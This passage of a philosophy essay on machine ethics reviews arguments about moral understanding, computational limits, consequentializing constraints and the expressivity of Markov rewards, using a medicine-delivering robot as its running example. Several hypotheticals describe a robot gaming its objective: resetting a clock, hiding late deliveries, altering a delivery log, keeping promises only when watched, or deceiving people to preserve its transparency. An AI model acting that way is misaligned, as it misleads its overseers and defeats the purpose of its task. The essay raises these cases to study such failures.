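Véliz gives two answers to the reply that behaving like a moral agent is enough. The first is that instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. For example, a machine told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and no list of exceptions would cover every new case. But this is a problem with crude instructions, which a being with feelings could follow too. The second answer is that people who build harmful systems would escape blame if everyone blamed the system. That is an excellent reason to keep blaming the builders, but it does not show what the system lacks.

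A better reply is to question the first premise. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can understand labour pain by drawing on other experiences, so the argument requires only some experience of suffering. It is unclear why understanding a promise should require even that. If Ana slept through the evening and never found out that the robot had casually broken its word, it would still have wronged her. To understand this, the robot has to know that she was entitled to rely on it, which a memory of pain would not teach it. Véliz could answer that entitlements mean nothing to a being to which nothing matters. That may show that the robot deserves neither praise nor blame, but the robot could still distinguish a promise from a deadline and act accordingly.

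Véliz also wrote that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This is out of date as a description of behaviour, because people now change what language models do by arguing with them, and models decline some tasks on moral grounds. Their behaviour does not settle whether they feel moved by the reasons they give.

### Advice from a particular life

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, focuses more on the life of the person who holds a moral opinion. In the main example, Adam has to decide what doctors should do for his father Zack, who is in a coma. If they stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything possible, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well.

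Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a garage's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are sensible but Adam is shallow, because a mortgage calculation would be the same for anyone, while the decision about Zack is Adam's own and any remorse he feels will be about what he did.

Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that moral advice gets part of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. Words that are profound when a wise person says them can be banal on a tea towel. A machine has no life that would let it "stand behind" its words, so its advice is worth no more than a book's. Sparrow also thinks we can't make sense of a machine's remorse unless the machine has a face and body as expressive as ours and a place in our daily lives.

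Sparrow therefore denies that machines have moral authority or responsibility, and in one sense denies that they understand ethics, since on this view a machine can be neither wise nor foolish. But this view, too, allows machines to represent moral features. Sparrow accepts that they can hold ethical information and that their choices can have better or worse consequences.

The example is weak because Adam would be almost as shallow if he had called a wise old friend and done what she said without further thought. He could have made the mistake of not thinking with any adviser. If the app had asked what Zack cared about, Adam would have had more to think about, and Sparrow agrees that facts and new ways of framing a problem can help no matter who supplies them. The point about remorse is stronger. Ana may reasonably find the robot's apology for being late hollow, though she can still use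 its explanation and the medicine.

### Rules with unintended readings

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, do challenge representation. Their interpretation problem is that any rule or goal can be read in unlimited ways, so a clever machine may find a reading that fits the words but defeats the purpose. If someone tells Ana's robot to bring her medicine before her clock strikes six, it could set the clock back and bring the medicine late.

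They use the flying wedge, an old tactic in American football, to illustrate the problem. The whole team linked arms in a V in front of the player with the ball and charged. No rule prohibited this at first, but the sport outlawed it because it was dangerous and boring. It went against values such as skill and artistry, which were not in the rules. A rule requiring artistic play would not have helped, because players would have had to interpret that rule too.

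Arvan's difficulty with the word "harm" is one case of this, but Badea and Artus argue more generally, also from Wittgenstein, that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so more careful wording would not solve the problem. They add that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world. For example, a chess program that interprets its goal strangely is harmless as long as it can only move chess pieces.

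The argument applies to people as well as machines, because the rules people give one another have just as many possible readings. Yet hardly anyone asked to fetch medicine by six would think of changing the clock. Wittgenstein himself concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and he pointed to training and shared practice. So a bad reading can exist without a machine being likely to adopt it. The likelihood depends on how the machine learned and who corrects it. The argument does show that a well-written list of rules cannot guarantee good behaviour by itself.

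Badea and Artus propose to show machines what people value instead of only telling them. A designer might give a machine the goal of being trusted by its trainers, then repeatedly watch what it does and adjust it. But that goal can also be misread. A delivery robot could pursue it by hiding its late deliveries, so the method would depend mostly on the watching and adjusting.

### How hard moral problems are to compute

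Even if all its states meant the right things, the robot would still have to decide what to do before the stranger died of cold. Stenseke analyses how many steps a computer needs to solve moral problems, and how quickly that number grows as the problems get bigger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n², and intractable if it grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does.

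A consequentialist robot with an oracle that instantly rates the outcome of any plan would have to ask about every plan to be certain of choosing the best. If it can help the stranger, call an ambulance, ring Ana or deliver the medicine, and a plan includes each action at most once, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. Order also matters, because if the robot rings Ana first, she has time to ask a neighbour for help. There are therefore 4 plans with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four, or 64 in total.

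| Possible actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion plans a second, working through the last figure would take about 210 years. A real robot has no oracle and must also predict consequences, which is intractable in general, even approximately. If it has to plan over an unlimited future and cannot observe everything relevant, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best plan.

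The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that knowing the value of one plan doesn't help predict the value of any other. In moral problems, the values of different plans are probably related. Any plan that leaves the stranger lying in the street without help is bad, so the robot could discard many plans at once. Stenseke acknowledges that small problems cause no difficulty and that many hard problems have good approximate solutions. The analysis focuses on the best solution because otherwise someone would have to decide how far from the best is acceptable.

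A rule like "never lie" is quick to apply, but Stenseke denies that deontology is simpler in general, because somebody has to justify the rules, and some rules require a lot of reasoning about other people. Finding a stable arrangement that is also fair to everyone is NP-hard, so the problem has no tractable solution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved.

Virtue ethics emphasises learning from experience, which moves much of the cost into training. Stenseke gives a standard formula for how many examples are enough to learn a rule from a finite list of candidates:

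n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the error rate we will tolerate, δ is the chance that learning fails, and |H| is the number of candidate rules. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, n = 20 × ln(100,000,000), or about 370 examples. If the candidates are instead every possible way of sorting the million or so situations in the earlier twenty-feature example, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, far more than there are situations. Narrowing the candidates in advance would reduce the number of examples needed, but the formula applies only if the right rule is still among them. Even when a few hundred examples are enough, finding the rule that fits them can be computationally intractable.

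Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. If human minds have similar limits, perfect moral people are impossible by the same standard. Stenseke also suggests, more usefully, that a moral theory meant to guide action should not demand calculations the agent cannot carry out. For example, Ana could hardly blame the robot for missing a slightly better plan if finding it would have taken two centuries.

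### How many people and how far ahead

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, ask what an agent should do with the limited computing it has. It can spend it on breadth, which is the number of individuals or groups it represents separately plus the number of links between them. Or it can spend it on depth, the number of steps ahead that it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, with breadth b and depth H,

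cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α, β and p are constants. Suppose all three equal 1 and the robot has 60 units to spend, so that b(1 + H) can be at most 60. If everyone affects everyone else, three people have three links between them, which makes b = 6, and the robot can look nine steps ahead. Five people have ten links, which makes b = 15 and allows only three steps. With ten people b is 55, and the robot cannot look even one step ahead. These figures flatter the robot, because the simple model leaves out the cost of searching through alternative plans.

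Kanwal and colleagues show how either kind of limit can lead to a bad decision. Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. The scores below penalise polarisation and disagreement, so the best score is the one closest to zero:

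| Time considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| First two steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| First ten steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Long run | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that considers only the first two steps sanctions the connector because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates, but it misses the resentment that later spreads through all of the connector's links. A program with too little breadth makes the same mistake for a different reason. If it represents the connector and the extremists as one group, it must treat all three alike and cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it looks.

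Kanwal and colleagues then describe ethical theories as ways to allocate computation. A utilitarian considers as many people as possible and looks a moderate distance ahead. A contractualist, who asks whether anyone could reasonably object, considers a few people in depth. A virtue ethicist relies on trained dispositions and does not look ahead, while a deontologist saves effort by ruling out some plans before the search begins. They call these descriptions caricatures. They also infer that two people with the same values may disagree only because one has thought about more people and the other has thought further ahead.

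That is plausible for many disagreements about policy, but less plausible as an account of the theories. The model scores each strategy by how much less welfare it produces than an agent with unlimited computing power would. A rule against breaking promises can then be justified only as a shortcut to good outcomes. Ross would have said that the promise to Ana gives the robot a reason to go to her even if the robot had unlimited computing power.

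## Whether an ethical act can be restated as a goal

Even if the robot had that unlimited computing power and represented its promise to Ana perfectly, its designer would still have to choose something for it to optimise. The obvious translation of "keep your promises" is "maximise the number of kept promises", but the robot could then raise its total by promising Ana every few seconds that it will still be in the room a moment later. If the goal is instead to "minimise the number of broken promises", the robot can get a perfect score by never promising anything.

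More careful counting might fix those faults, but the goal has a worse one. Suppose that nobody has fallen in the street this evening, but the robots that belong to Ana's neighbours Maria and Omar are stuck behind a jammed gate, and each has promised its owner a delivery by six. If Ana's robot spends half an hour freeing them, they will keep their promises but it will break its own. Under either version of the goal, it should free them, because one broken promise is fewer than two. Most people would send the robot to Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a human version of the case in which, according to common sense, Abe must not break his promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs.

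Philosophers call this kind of prohibition an agent-relative constraint. It rules out an act even when doing it would prevent others from committing more acts of that kind, and it gives each agent a different aim. Ana's robot should ensure that Ana's robot keeps its promises, and Maria's robot should ensure that Maria's robot does. "Maximise kept promises" is agent-neutral because it gives all three robots the same aim.

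### Putting the act into the outcome

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by happiness. Other rankings are possible, and some philosophers choose rankings that imitate rival theories. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes doing this by taking whatever the rival theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory.

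Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* divides the recipe into two steps. The first is to count the act as part of its own outcome. If I lie, one consequence is that I have told a lie, although my lying doesn't cause that fact the way it might cause an argument. Likewise, if the robot breaks its promise by stopping for the stranger, the broken promise is part of the outcome, and a designer can penalize it.

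The second move is to give each agent its own ranking. To see why this is necessary, let a, m and o be the badness of a broken promise by Ana's, Maria's and Omar's robots. If each robot must keep its own promise even when the other two will break theirs, a single ranking has to satisfy all of these:

- a > m + o
- m > a + o
- o > a + m

Adding the three inequalities gives a + m + o > 2(a + m + o). This is true only if a + m + o is negative, which would mean that broken promises are good on balance. Mark Schroeder's *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (2007) makes the same point with three potential murderers, Franz, Hans and Jens. Nothing is special about Franz, so a ranking that treats his murders as the worst gives the wrong answer for the other two.

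The contradiction disappears if each robot uses a ranking of its own. With penalties invented for the purpose, it might look like this:

| What happens | Penalty in this robot's ranking |
|---|---|
| An injured stranger gets no help | 10 |
| This robot breaks a promise now | 7 |
| This robot breaks a promise later | 3 |
| Another robot breaks a promise | 1 |

Ana's robot now leaves the other two behind the gate, because it receives a penalty of 2 for their broken promises and would receive 7 for breaking its own. It still stops for the stranger, since 7 is less than 10. The penalty for the broken promise remains in the outcome even though the stranger's need outweighs it, which preserves something of Ross's idea that an outweighed duty still counts. A designer could reduce the penalty if the robot rings Ana to explain.

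The table separates *now* from *later* because of a further case. Suppose that the robot could skip tonight's delivery to have a repair, and that without the repair it will break two promises tomorrow. Baumann points out that non-consequentialist theories typically forbid someone to break a promise even to prevent more breaches of their own. If every breach by this robot cost 3, it would skip the delivery, at a cost of 3 instead of 6. With the higher penalty for breaking a promise now, it goes to Ana, at a cost of 6 instead of 7. (An absolute ban would need an infinite penalty. With these numbers, the robot would break its promise to prevent eight breaches by others.)

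A disturbing side effect of this solution is that the robot's ranking changes from day to day. Today it ranks breaking one promise tomorrow above allowing two breaches the day after, because all three breaches lie in the future and a penalty of 3 is less than a penalty of 6. Tomorrow, breaking the first promise will carry a penalty of 7, so the robot will refuse. The robot therefore has a reason today to restrict what it can choose tomorrow.

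### Verdicts that no ranking can match

Campbell Brown doubts that the recipe works for every theory. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, represents a moral theory as a function R. For an agent i and a set A of possible worlds that the agent could bring about, Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds that the agent may choose. Brown proves that a single ranking from best to worst can reproduce R exactly when R meets three conditions:

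- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so that any two agents with the same options may do the same things.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so that at least one option is always permitted.
- Dominance: if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one situation, y is forbidden in every situation in which x is available.

Agent-relative constraints violate agent neutrality, which is why the robots needed separate rankings. Brown objects that separate rankings do not add up to one thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. The theory doesn't settle whether a breach by Ana's robot, in its own ranking, is better or worse than a breach by Maria's robot, in its own, so many combined rankings fit equally well. This is awkward for a philosopher who wants to say what goodness is, but it needn't trouble a designer, who wants a function that works and doesn't mind if there are others.

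Moral dilemmas are harder to preserve when a theory is restated as a goal. Suppose the robot has carelessly promised to be at Ana's flat at six and at Maria's sister's house across town at the same time. On a theory that forbids all promise-breaking, whatever the robot does is wrong. But a goal ranks the robot's options, and any finite list of options has at least one that no other beats, so the ranking always permits something. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts it in consequentialism's favour that it rules them out. Still, a robot that classes its choice as permitted may have no reason to be more careful about what it promises.

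Dominance sounds technical, but ordinary judgements violate it. Brown's example is a theory on which an option is good enough if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best option would:

| Well-being of the three options | Pass mark | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

No ranking can satisfy both rows, because the first requires the option worth 80 to rank below the one worth 100, and the second requires it to rank at least as high.

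Frances Kamm's case of the burning building has the same structure. One may watch unless one could keep a promise instead, and one may save the child whether or not keeping the promise is an option. Brown's proof shows that no ranking of outcomes fits both judgements.

A consequentialiser can divide the outcomes more finely, so that "watched when there was nothing else to do" and "watched when one could have kept a promise" are ranked separately. Brown's proof assumes that any set of worlds could be somebody's options, and he acknowledges that restricting the possible choices might avoid its conclusion. For a robot, the designer would have to record the options the robot turned down as part of the outcome. That would work, but the more of the situation each outcome includes, the closer the ranking comes to being just a list of verdicts.

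### What the numbers measure

Such a list is also the surest way to build a ranking. The encyclopedia entry describes a method, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, that ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. If a consistent ranking exists, this method will find it. But someone must already know which acts are permissible, so the ranking only records moral judgements that have already been made.

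Consequentialisers often want to avoid utilitarianism's uglier verdicts while keeping part of its appeal, the thought that it is always permissible to do what has the best outcome. Mark Schroeder argues that the recipe loses this thought. It says instead that each agent may always do what is best *relative to that agent*, and it is unclear what this means. It can't mean "best for that agent", because keeping a promise often leaves one worse off. Nor can it mean "best in that agent's opinion", because Franz, Hans and Jens can't all be right that their own murders are the worst. If the phrase is only a technical term, the theory would be just as attractive with "most orange" in place of "best".

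The main reply explains the ranking by what each agent has reason to prefer. James Dreier thinks it is fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse. *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to* (Suikkanen, 2009) answers Schroeder similarly. This gives the ranking a meaning, but one that non-consequentialists can accept too. According to the encyclopedia entry, Benjamin Sachs pointed out that they can hold the same preferences and still explain why acts are wrong as they did before.

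A robot would learn just as well from points labelled "orange" as from any others. Schroeder's argument still matters to a designer because nobody can check the points independently. We can ask whether pain is bad without first deciding what the robot should do, but we can check whether 7 is the right penalty for a broken promise only by looking at the choices it produces.

Those choices don't determine the size of the penalties, either. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the robot detects a figure on the ground and estimates a 50% chance that the person needs help. With the penalties in the table, walking on has an expected penalty of 5 and stopping has a penalty of 7, so the robot walks on. If the penalty for abandoning a stranger is raised from 10 to 20, the robot's choices in the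 earlier cases, where the facts were certain, stay the same. But walking past the figure now has an expected penalty of 10, so the robot stops. A designer would therefore also need moral judgements about risky cases, which are often the judgements people are least sure of.

### An aim of one's own

Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defends the project by comparing it with its main competitor, which treats a constraint as an absolute limit on what agents may do in pursuit of their ends. Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. The project instead gives each agent an end that only respecting the constraint would achieve, and this end takes priority over reducing breaches in general. Portmore understands "end" broadly, so a person achieves the end of running simply by running. Ana's robot would have the end of keeping its own promises.

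Ends handle exceptions more easily than absolute limits do. Hardly anyone thinks that killing is always wrong, so an absolute limit on killing has to include the exceptions in its wording. Portmore's example prohibits intentionally killing an innocent, unthreatening person against their will unless doing so produces at least 1,000 units of goodness. A limit on promise-breaking would need one exception for helping a stranger who has fallen, another for fires, and so on. Ends don't need these clauses because one end can outweigh another, which suits Ana's case well. But Portmore also counts Ross's theory as one that works by weighing ends, and Ross was not a consequentialist. The argument therefore supports weighing but leaves open whether the things weighed are outcomes.

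Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, tries to keep a single ranking for everyone. Many consequentialists judge an act by the outcomes the agent expects, which depend on how she thinks of things. For example, if Lois Lane's phone has enough battery for only one call before aliens destroy the world, she should call Superman rather than Clark Kent, even though they are the same person, because she thinks of Clark Kent as a nerdy colleague. Similarly, "I break my promise" and "Ana's robot breaks its promise" can describe the same event, but only Ana's robot can think of that event as "I break my promise".

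A single ranking can therefore place "I break my promise" below "two others break theirs" without contradiction. When Maria's robot uses the ranking, its own breach ranks lowest, and a breach by Ana's robot counts as one of the others. All three robots can run the same program, provided it has a variable that identifies the robot running it.

The constraint then depends on the robot's ability to recognise itself. In another of Howard's examples, a well-off person queues for a free month of groceries, learns that only one prize is left, and decides that the woman in the next queue should have it, not realising that the woman is her own reflection. A robot could make a similar mistake if it read in the building's delivery log that unit 7 was about to break a promise, without realising that it was itself unit 7. It would treat the breach as another robot's and give the breach a penalty of 1.

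Howard acknowledges that showing the ranking is possible doesn't justify it. Someone still has to explain why I should rank my breaking a promise as worse than two other people breaking theirs. The natural answer is that the promise is mine to keep, which is what the non-consequentialist already said.

### The gangster's coffee

All these replies are based on the premise that the aim is to match a theory's verdicts about which acts are right. Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that matching only these verdicts leaves out the ones most important to Aristotle and Kant. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who pays for his coffee. An honest customer does the same, and on many theories both have done the right thing. But Aristotle distinguishes doing what is just from acting justly. To act justly, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for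 its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. The gangster doesn't pay for the sake of paying justly, and surely doesn't act from such a character.

Hurley argues that if consequentialisers rank only what people do, they treat the gangster and the customer alike, which contradicts Aristotle's verdict. If they also rank why people do it, the best outcome is that someone performs the right act for the right reasons, as Aristotle understands them. That matches the verdict, but Hurley says it just restates Aristotle's theory and is no longer a substantive kind of consequentialism.

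Hurley uses an analogy with belief to argue that "acting justly" is a judgement about the act and not only about the person. If someone believes a truth for bad reasons, we say that the belief falls short of knowledge, which is a criticism of the belief as well as the believer. The analogy is reasonable, though a consequentialist can reject it. The second option is also less of a defeat than Hurley suggests, because some consequentialisers, including Dreier, want to show that the two kinds of theory differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. They would welcome the conclusion that the converted theory is just Aristotle's.

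Hurley's description of what the gangster does next is useful to a designer because it shows how his reasons affect his behaviour when circumstances vary. He might pick a pocket to get the money for the coffee. If he learns that the security camera is broken, he might leave without paying, and if the barista gives him too much change, he keeps it. Similarly, a robot that has kept every promise under observation could be keeping them for Ana's sake or because it is being watched.

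S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that moral theories are meant to explain why acts are right, as well as identify which acts are. He cites Kamm's view that people are inviolable, meaning that their status makes it wrong to treat them in certain ways. No act can give people more of this status or take it away, so it is not something to promote. A consequentialised version of the view would attach a penalty to violations, which is a different concern from respecting people's status. Ana's claim on the robot is similar. She is owed the medicine whether or not the robot brings it, and a penalty for failing to bring it doesn't explain what she is owed or why.

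An ethical act can easily be restated as a goal, but this is no evidence that outcomes make acts right, because the conversion also works in reverse. Baumann describes taking every verdict of a consequentialist theory and writing it as a command that doesn't mention outcomes. The philosopher Shelly Kagan dismissed such a list as a shopping list. Philosophers can group some of the commands under more general principles, but the argument holds even for the ungrouped list.

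### Making and doing

Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and doing (*praxis*) in the *Nicomachean Ethics* gives a more radical reason to doubt that ethical acts have goals in the designer's sense. Making aims at a product separate from the activity. A builder, for example, aims at a house, which a buyer can judge without knowing how the builder behaved. Doing has no such product, because acting well is itself the end.

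The robot's errand includes both a product and a doing. The product is the medicine on Ana's table at six, and the doing is keeping the promise to bring it. If the robot forgot and a neighbour happened to bring the medicine, it would be just as useful to Ana, but the robot would not have kept its promise. "Medicine delivered by six" is therefore a good objective for a courier, but it leaves out part of what keeping a promise requires.

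The consequentialiser can reply that the outcome includes the act. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who act intentionally always aim to make the world go a certain way, even if all they aim at is performing the act. This shows that an act without a separate product can appear in a ranking, but not that the person who acts well is guided by the ranking. Someone who visits a sick friend may be thinking of the friend, not of bringing about a world that contains a visit.

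### Promoting kindness kindly

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) applies this Aristotelian tradition to AI. It opens with the claim that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. On this view, people instead have practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources in which actions that score well by the standards tend to lead to more such actions later.

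Mathematics is the main example. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, often of quite different kinds. A mathematician who cares about the subject's future can therefore serve it very well by doing good mathematics now. The essay summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly" and extends it to virtues. A person devoted to kindness wants more of it in the future, in herself and in others, but will pursue it only by kind means. Similarly, Ana's robot could help Maria's and Omar's robots become more reliable after it has delivered her medicine.

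The essay sketches how such an agent would decide. Let x(a) be the kindness of an act a, and X the total kindness of the agent's later acts. The agent picks the act with the highest value of

U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(expected X, given a)

where f and g both have upper limits and g's is much lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3, and put faithfulness to promises in the place of kindness:

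| Act | Faithfulness now | Future faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on time | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ring Ana, fit a better battery, deliver ten minutes late | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Skip the delivery for a complete overhaul | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The robot accepts a small lapse in exchange for a large improvement, but it will not abandon Ana, no matter how many future promises the overhaul would save, because the second term can never exceed 3.

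Although the essay argues against goals, its formula still gives the agent something to maximise. The essay acknowledges this in its notes, since any pattern of behaviour can be rewritten as a utility function. It opposes a narrower kind of agent, one that values outcomes more or less independently of its own acts. The test is to take a complete history of the world and change only whether the agent performed the act in question. If the agent's valuation of the history hardly changes, the agent is a consequentialist in the essay's sense. Portmore's robot, which heavily penalises its own present breaches, would not be one. A note also proposes a third term for other agents' acts, which yields the same three levels as the penalties above: the agent's present act, its later acts, and everyone else's acts. The formula is very close to a consequentialised constraint with ceilings added.

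The remaining disagreement is about what such an agent should care about, and the essay gives two good arguments. First, an agent that maximises future kindness relies on its present idea of kindness, even if that idea is mistaken, and will remake a great deal to get more of whatever fits it. People are much surer that they want kind treatment here and now than that they want this. Second, unkind means strengthen unkind tendencies, whether in an organisation or in a network under training. For example, a government that promotes democracy with a secret police, and pays the police for every enemy of democracy they report, may end up being run by the police.

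The essay considers transparency, one of the properties that safety researchers want in an AI. An AI that tried to maximise its lifetime transparency might deceive people today to stop them from making it less transparent tomorrow. The essay suggests that a capable system would treat a flat rule against lying as something to work around. An AI that promoted transparency by transparent means would avoid the first problem and might avoid the second.

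All of this depends on the empirical assumption that there is almost always an act that is both very kind and effective at spreading kindness. The essay supports this with examples and allows for exceptions, such as a billionaire who offers 100 billion dollars to mathematics if a leading mathematician will do long division by hand. The assumption seems plausible for promises, because people give more responsibility to those who keep their word. But the essay concedes that some harmful ways of acting also spread, so the ability to spread can't be what makes a practice good.

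It is also unclear where a practice ends. Opening a programming console is presumably part of an AI mathematician's work. The essay asks whether turning the Earth into computers would be too, and finds the question complex. It relies on virtues that apply everywhere, such as kindness and honesty, to regulate the other practices. Acting morally then depends almost entirely on those virtues, which are the hardest part to specify.

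### Rewards for acts and for histories

If a designer tried to put the essay's picture into an ordinary reward function, with 1 point for each promise the robot keeps and −1 for each one it breaks, adding up the rewards would turn "keep your promise" into "maximise my kept promises". This is the naive translation with *my* added. The function seems agent-relative in the right way because it rewards only the robot's own acts, but training favours the largest total. On the evening when the robot can skip Ana's delivery for a repair, delivering and then breaking two promises tomorrow gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Skipping the delivery and keeping both gives −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the robot leaves Ana waiting.

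Discounting later rewards can prevent this. If each day's delay cuts a reward to a tenth, delivering earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 and skipping earns −1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.8. Because the discount is the same every day, the robot's preferences today now match its preferences tomorrow. But discounting also makes the robot careless. Keeping tomorrow's promise rather than breaking it is worth 2 points tomorrow but only 0.2 today, so if the energy for a trip to the pharmacy tonight takes away 0.3 points, the robot won't go, and Ana will have no medicine tomorrow.

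A ceiling on the total reward would not help by itself, since any increasing function of the total ranks known outcomes in the same order as the total does. The ceiling has to apply to the future separately from the present act, as in the formula for U. The Gradient also lists conditions that training would have to meet, none of which the choice of formula can guarantee. The model that rates acts for kindness must generalise, kind acts must usually bring in the resources for further kindness, and the system must be able to grow more capable without growing less kind. After training, the system should be good enough at recognising kindness to help produce a better rating model.

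Scoring whole histories lets the designer take more into account. A history can include the conversation at noon, Ana's call at five, the stranger, the apology and the options that the robot turned down. The score can then distinguish a kept promise from a delivery that happened by luck, and a broken promise from one the robot was released from. If histories can be ranked consistently, the score can match the verdicts as closely as the designer knows them. Whether rewards for single steps can reproduce every such score is a separate, formal question.

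The score still leaves out the robot's reason for acting. Two robots could produce the same history even if one has reasons like the honest customer's and the other has reasons like the gangster's. The designer could try to score the computations behind the behaviour too, but would then need to know which internal states amount to acting for Ana's sake, and current methods for reading networks are far from able to identify them. It is more practical to vary the circumstances, for example by switching off the delivery log and checking whether the robot still delivers the medicine.

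The difference matters most when the designer has made a mistake. Suppose the score counts a promise as broken only if the log shows a missed delivery. A robot that seeks the highest-scoring history then has a reason to alter the log when it is running late. If the robot instead goes because it owes Ana the medicine, the faulty score gives it no reason to alter the log, and it will probably call her to say that it's on its way.

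## What a reward function can and cannot express

A score for a whole history is of little use to a standard reinforcement learning program, which needs a reward at each step. The usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The designer therefore has to find numbers for single steps that give every better history a higher total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis proposes that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of one number received over time.

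Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences have to be like for this to be true. The preferences they consider compare histories, as well as gambles between histories. The first four conditions are the classic ones from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
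- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions can be represented by a score u for each history, with gambles ranked by their expected score. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which it raises the score. But that amount may depend on everything that happened before, so a Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Take two continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each:

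u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable Markov reward exists exactly when preferences meet all five conditions. Ordinary morality often violates the fifth, because what someone did earlier can change which of two later acts is better.

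### Treating like cases alike

Suppose Ana lets her robot run errands for the neighbours when it has time. Maria asks it to collect her prescription in the morning, and Omar asks it to collect his in the afternoon. Their needs are the same, and the robot has promised neither of them anything. It may help both or refuse both, but helping only one would be unfair.

If the state records only who is asking, the designer has four rewards to choose: M₁ for helping Maria, M₀ for refusing her, and O₁ and O₀ for the same decisions about Omar. Two of the comparisons that fairness requires are:

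- Helping both must beat helping only Maria. M₁ + O₁ > M₁ + O₀, so O₁ > O₀.
- Refusing both must beat helping only Omar. M₀ + O₀ > M₀ + O₁, so O₀ > O₁.

No numbers satisfy both. Discounting does not help, since it multiplies O₁ and O₀ by the same factor. The fifth condition fails because the decision about Maria reverses the ranking of the two decisions about Omar.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used the mirror image of this example, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states. They considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, or as an ordering of histories of a fixed length. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction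 it picks. (In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho restate the result informally as if every environment had an acceptable set that no reward could express. That goes too far, because in an environment with only one state the designer can simply reward the acceptable actions.)

The designer could escape the contradiction by picking one of the two fair policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any single policy without randomness has a Markov reward, which pays 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for anything else. This resembles the consequentialiser's trick of ranking every permissible act above every impermissible one. But it can rank the other policies badly. Suppose the designer decides that the robot should help both neighbours and pays 1 for each:

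| The robot helps | Fair? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| both | yes | 2 |
| only Maria | no | 1 |
| only Omar | no | 1 |
| neither | yes | 0 |

When the battery will last for only one trip, this robot will help one neighbour and refuse the other, although refusing both would be fair. For a related reason, Skalse and Abate mostly define a task as an ordering of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

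### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

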